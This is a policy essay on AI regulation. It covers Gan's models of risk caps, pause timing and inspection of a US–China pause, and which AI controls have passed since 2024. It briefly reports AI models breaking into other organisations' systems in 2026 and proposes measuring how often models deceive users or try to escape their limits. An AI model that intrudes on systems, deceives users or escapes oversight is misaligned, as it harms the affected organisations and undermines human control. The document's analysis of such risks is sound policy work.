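A government that adopts such a plan promises both to keep the danger below some level and to finish before a rival catches up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger of later models.

His scenario covers the same period of development as his model of three racing labs. At full speed, that development again takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe. The government caps the three companies' combined hazard rate at about 4.9% a month and allows no advance to arrive more than 12 months late, so the companies have at most 30 months.

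Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were only half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires research to be at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

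A shorter lead makes this harder. If the rival needed only six months to catch up, the companies would have 24 months and the minimum would rise to 72%. Estimates of the gap with China therefore matter for safety as well as national power.

The 57% is a bare minimum because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan also describes a policy that could work. For the first year, the labs spend all their computing power on safety. That power quadruples over the year, so development work that would have taken half of it at the start now takes an eighth. The labs then repeat the original 18 months of development at the original speed and put the rest of their computing power into safety research. This keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

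The table compares this policy with a cheaper one and with full speed. Customers lose services because they get less computing power and because better models arrive later.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research (Gan's assumption = 100%) | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services over two years | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None | None |
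| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power for safety | 69% | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% of computing power for safety | 100% | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

Customers would get nothing for 30 months, yet the five-year loss is only 13%, which is small for so much safety. The loss is low because computing power and AI quality grow so fast in the scenario that most of the value comes near the end. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts could not survive two and a half years without revenue unless someone else paid its bills. The policy with the smaller loss would be easier to accept, but it fails if safety research is even slightly less productive than Gan assumes.

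The calculation also overstates what customers would gain from full speed, because it assumes that no catastrophe would interrupt their services, even though there is a 75% chance that one would.

### Why these are not forecasts

The main inputs are judgments. The one-year deadline, like the 18 months and the 75%, comes from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan derived the productivity of safety research indirectly from the same example. The group guessed that its risk cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%, and he calculated how productive research would have to be for a one-year pause to achieve this. His scenario therefore cannot show that safety research works well, because it starts from a guess that it does.

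People who think AI is less dangerous can still use the model. By the same formula, about six months of safety work would be enough if the full-speed risk were 10% and the cap stayed the same. Gan instead lowers the cap in line with the risk, which leaves the required productivity unchanged.

If safety research achieves nothing, some kinds of slowdown raise the chance of catastrophe, because a lab that develops AI more slowly spends longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, fixed minimum shares for customers and safety that used up the whole year would then raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points.

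Gan's results also conflict with the AI Futures Project's advice on timing. The group would rather slow down late, when the risk is highest and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause does the most good at the beginning, because whatever researchers learn protects every later model. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive as AI improves and early lessons also lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to pause is just over nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27%, from 30% with an immediate pause.

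### What researchers could measure

Researchers could test how AI rules affect innovation by using the method Aghion and his colleagues used in France. If a law applied only to models that used more than a certain amount of computing power, they could check whether developers built unusually many models just below the limit. They could also count new safety methods as well as new products, to see whether developers had shifted their work toward safety or simply done less.

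The new defences against distillation are close to an experiment on how a slowdown would affect the American lead. If Chinese labs fall to about 13 months behind on private tests, the Institute for Progress is probably right about how much they depend on copying American models. If they stay six months behind even though the defences hold, they need those models less than the institute thinks, and an American slowdown would be riskier. Tighter rules on chip rental began at around the same time, which complicates the test, but researchers could separate the two effects by comparing labs that relied heavily on rented chips with labs that did not.

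They would also need to estimate how long China will take to reach the present American level, because that decides how long a pause can last. Most published figures instead estimate how long ago American models reached China's present level, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Independent tests of unreleased models would at least make attempts to measure it more credible.

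The productivity of safety research is the hardest to measure, since nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. But researchers could apply the safety methods available in January and those available in July to separate copies of the same model, and compare how often each copy deceives its users or tries to escape its limits. They could then test both sets of methods on a stronger model. If the methods still worked, an early pause would make more sense, and if they failed, it would be better to save some of the pause for later.

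## Which controls have been politically feasible

Since 2024, governments seem to have adopted AI controls only when they don't delay the more capable AI that customers, investors and officials want. If this hypothesis is right, disclosure rules, audits, bans on narrow uses and limits on foreign rivals are likely to pass, while caps, licences and pauses that bind a country's own developers are likely to fail.

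The table lists the main cases. Its third column shows only whether a measure would delay more capable models, not whether it would make existing ones safer.

| Measure | What it requires | Does it slow capability? | Who bears the cost | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits, a means of shutdown, and no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | It could | Frontier developers | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
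| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No | Frontier developers, lightly | Law since 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar disclosures, plus a state oversight office | Not in its final form | Frontier developers, lightly | Law in a weaker form, with effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of safeguards | Hardly | Frontier developers | Law, with audits from 2028 |
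| California SB 813 | Voluntary certification by private bodies, in return for some protection from lawsuits | No | People who sue after an accident | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Federal attempts to bar state AI laws | States give up some or all AI rules | No, they remove limits | People whom state rules protect | No statute, but an executive order |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management and human oversight in areas such as hiring | Little | Companies that sell or use the systems | Law, but the EU postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028 |
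| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Risk assessment, with a power to take models off the market | It could | Mostly American developers | Law |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits | No | The six signatories | Voluntary, with first deadlines in December 2026 |
| American chip export controls | Licences for sales of advanced chips to China | Yes, in China | Chinese developers and American chip makers | Looser from December 2025, partly tighter from November 2026 |
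| US–China AI dialogue | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | No | Almost nobody | Agreed in September 2026 |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills in Congress | Testing, with a government power to block dangerous models | They could | Frontier developers | Not law |

### State laws with and without a power to stop a release

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that size was the wrong test because it ignored whether a model would be used in risky settings, and because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that the bill could therefore give the public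 a false sense of security, and he worried that it might hold back useful innovation.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, so his objection to judging models by their size can't have been decisive. The new law requires much less. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose safety concerns, but none of these provisions stops a release. The comparison is imperfect because an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended more transparency and may have persuaded him on the merits.

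New York followed the same pattern with a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. Illinois then went further than either state by requiring yearly audits. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations there.

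Developers accept audits more readily than a power to stop a release because a delay can cost them far more. Suppose an audit costs a developer $10 million a year, and holding back a new model for a month costs it 5% of that month's revenue. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the delay would cost it nearly $300 million, almost thirty times as much as the audit.

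Still, it would be too strong to call the ban on risky releases "politically infeasible", because majorities in two state legislatures voted for it before the governor blocked it in each state. California's SB 813 also fits the hypothesis badly. It would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers some protection in court, which would probably have saved the industry money, but it did not pass in 2025.

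### How France changed sides

A country's support for AI controls can weaken once it has a developer of its own, as France's did. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of these models should regulate themselves. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects the change with Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of the act "could kill Mistral". American pressure cannot explain the change, which came more than a year before Trump returned to office.

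The EU adopted rules for general-purpose models in its AI Act. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could keep a dangerous model off a large market, and no American law gives officials anything as explicit. But they apply to sales in Europe rather than training in California, and they fall mainly on foreign companies because Europe has few frontier developers. The hypothesis predicts that a government would find such a rule easier to impose on foreign companies than on its own.

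The act's broad duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. A month before, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added narrow bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was a fair reason for some delay. But high-risk duties do little to slow frontier models, so their postponement suggests that governments want to protect ordinary businesses from costs as well as protect the race for capability.

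### Limits on a rival also limit the seller

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions are hard to keep because American chipmakers lose sales, even though a limit on a rival should be the easiest kind to maintain. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

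Political support for restrictions grew again in November, amid allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip limits to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Officials want to stay ahead of China, but they also listen to Nvidia, which wants to sell there, and their policy has shifted back and forth between the two.

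### Efforts to stop the states

Congress has not barred states from regulating AI, although industry groups have given it an economic reason to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

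The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to sue states. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Neither measure is a statute. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association asked Congress in November to preserve state authority.

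Lawsuits may still have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the lawsuits may not have been the cause, since Kraus notes that Polis already supported a federal moratorium on state laws in 2025.

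### Licences and pauses that do exist

Governments do sometimes restrict their own developers. China requires companies to pass a security assessment, much like a licence, before they offer most generative AI services to the public. But the assessments are mainly meant to control what people can read and say, and they don't limit how capable a model can be.

The American government has also come close to licensing frontier models. Its vetting of new models is formally voluntary, but in June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. In September a coalition complained that the framework for these reviews was still secret (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*,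 2026). Developers and the public cannot tell in advance what would lead officials to block a model. An administration that rejects binding rules may find a private arrangement easier to accept because it can relax it at any time.

The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are the clearest case of people slowing AI at home. Texas's pause on connecting data centres to the grid also restricts access to power, which developers badly need. But developers can often build somewhere else. If one in ten possible sites closes and the other nine have room, the total amount built hardly changes. It would change if most states adopted similar restrictions.

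The original hypothesis is therefore too broad. Governments do restrict their own developers to control speech, respond to an immediate security fear or protect a local power supply. But no government in the table has adopted a public, binding rule whose main purpose is to delay more capable models at home. Few such rules have reached a vote, so their absence may partly reflect how rarely anyone has proposed them.

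### Before and after the summer of 2026

Incidents might make stricter rules possible by showing people the danger. The disclosures that began in July 2026, when AI models broke into other organisations' systems, allow a rough comparison.

In early June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in the House that would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 23 July, days after news of the first break-in, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It still barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

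More disclosures followed, but Congress passed nothing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord instead. Florida went further, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In October, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The FTC demanded documents about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

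By early December the proposals in Congress were much stricter. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER**, in Trahan's revised version, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR**, a Senate bill, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
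- **SAFE**, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable, or how many resources go into developing them.

SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address the pace of AI development. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

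The period between June and December included an election as well as the incidents. Democrats, who were already more hostile to overriding state laws, won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The order of events suggests that the election did more than the incidents to protect state laws, since the bill introduced just after the first break-in still limited the states, and Trahan did not propose protecting stronger state laws until 19 November. The power to slow capability growth is easier to link to the incidents and to the developers' own calls for pacing. But voters' alarm about AI probably also helped the Democrats, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the election from those of the incidents.

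The new Democratic majority will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so it will still need Republican votes. Overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican senators. Overriding a veto requires 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that chip export controls and stronger protection against model theft could win that much support, and perhaps also incident reporting, whistleblower protections and "kill switches". Apart from kill switches, these are the disclosure rules and limits on rivals that the hypothesis favours. So far, incidents have changed what legislators propose much more than what they can pass.

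### What a binding international limit would need

A country that limits its own developers may not make the world safer if a rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his earlier scenario with a foreign competitor that starts six months behind and takes fewer precautions. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone adopts a ceiling on monthly risk, the chance rises to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. A policy that fixes capability research at 5% of computing power and safety research at 25% lowers the chance to 41%. A government could therefore have good reason to reject some domestic caps, but not to reject all of them.

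The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but nothing in their agreements slows its development. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

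Chatham House thinks neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement now. The United States can regulate its companies on its own if it wants to, and China cannot let outsiders examine its confidential models and training methods. The institute expects that a lasting system may come only after a crisis.

If both governments wanted a pause, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Gan discusses one plan in which both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. He then asks how long such an agreement could last.

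In his example, each country values its survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and expects half of that control if neither gets ahead. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are then:

- 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause
- 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race
- 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other never responds
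- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

A country that discovers cheating in time does better to restart its own programme, which gives it 1.0 instead of 0.6. The cheat then also gets 1.0. If p is the chance that inspectors discover the cheating in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, and it stops being worthwhile when p reaches 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most of it. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a country that feared an irrational rival would want much better monitoring.

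The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to discover cheating. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To keep that chance at 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring reduces each country's benefit by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction greater than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause.

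| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though neither country has visibly advanced. The agreement would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. A leader that needed two months to restart its programme could rely on the agreement for only 10.9 months. If the two countries also verified that they were doing the same safety research, the pause would be safer and could last 25.5 months. Since the growth of computing power causes the problem, a treaty that limited new chips as well as their use should last longer still.

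Evenly matched countries find it harder to agree. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start at the original monitoring cost, although one could at half that cost. Export controls therefore have a second purpose, because keeping China's computing power lower would leave more time to detect a breach. But China might then reject a treaty that locked in its disadvantage, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

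The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the values of survival and control himself and says that no evidence guides them. He also assumes that being overtaken temporarily is as bad as losing. Yet in his own scenario, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still reach the final level of AI first, so cheating by the follower might not matter much. The results also change if governments believe the scenario's higher risks. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart development, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

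Despite these weaknesses, the model shows that negotiators would have to agree on how to count chips, how quickly each side could respond, and when to review the terms. A country might let inspectors count its chips even if it refused to show them its AI models. Participants in the current dialogue could prepare for inspections by agreeing on what counts as an incident and how to test an AI model, but talks cannot replace them.

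### A base for stricter rules, or a substitute

Supporters of the adopted measures see them as first steps towards stricter rules. California required disclosure, New York added an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. A regulator must be able to measure capabilities to limit their growth, and audits and incident reports build some of the skills and records needed. Two of the three bills in Congress would rely on independent organisations to check models, and the Illinois law will give such organisations customers. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws can set a national standard before Congress acts.

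Critics see the same measures as a way to avoid stricter rules. The June 2026 draft was an open trade of audits for a freeze on state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, as objecting that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that a federal law modelled on those of New York and Illinois would meet less industry resistance because OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the state laws. Their involvement makes such a law easier to pass, but it may also mean that the law requires little the companies would not do anyway.

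So far, the state laws seem to be more a base for stronger rules than a substitute for them, because each has allowed for stronger rules and later states have passed them. The federal evidence is less encouraging. Trump presented the Accord as self-regulation in the same month that members of his party blocked safety bills, though they might have blocked the bills without the Accord.

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the Accord's signatories promised internal controls, internal teams, outside auditors and independent board committees. They agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. As Gan points out, the Accord contains no penalties, so an auditor's objection would delay a release only if the company chose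 to act on it. If the first objection to a finished model is made public, outsiders will learn more from it about the Accord's value than they can from the text.
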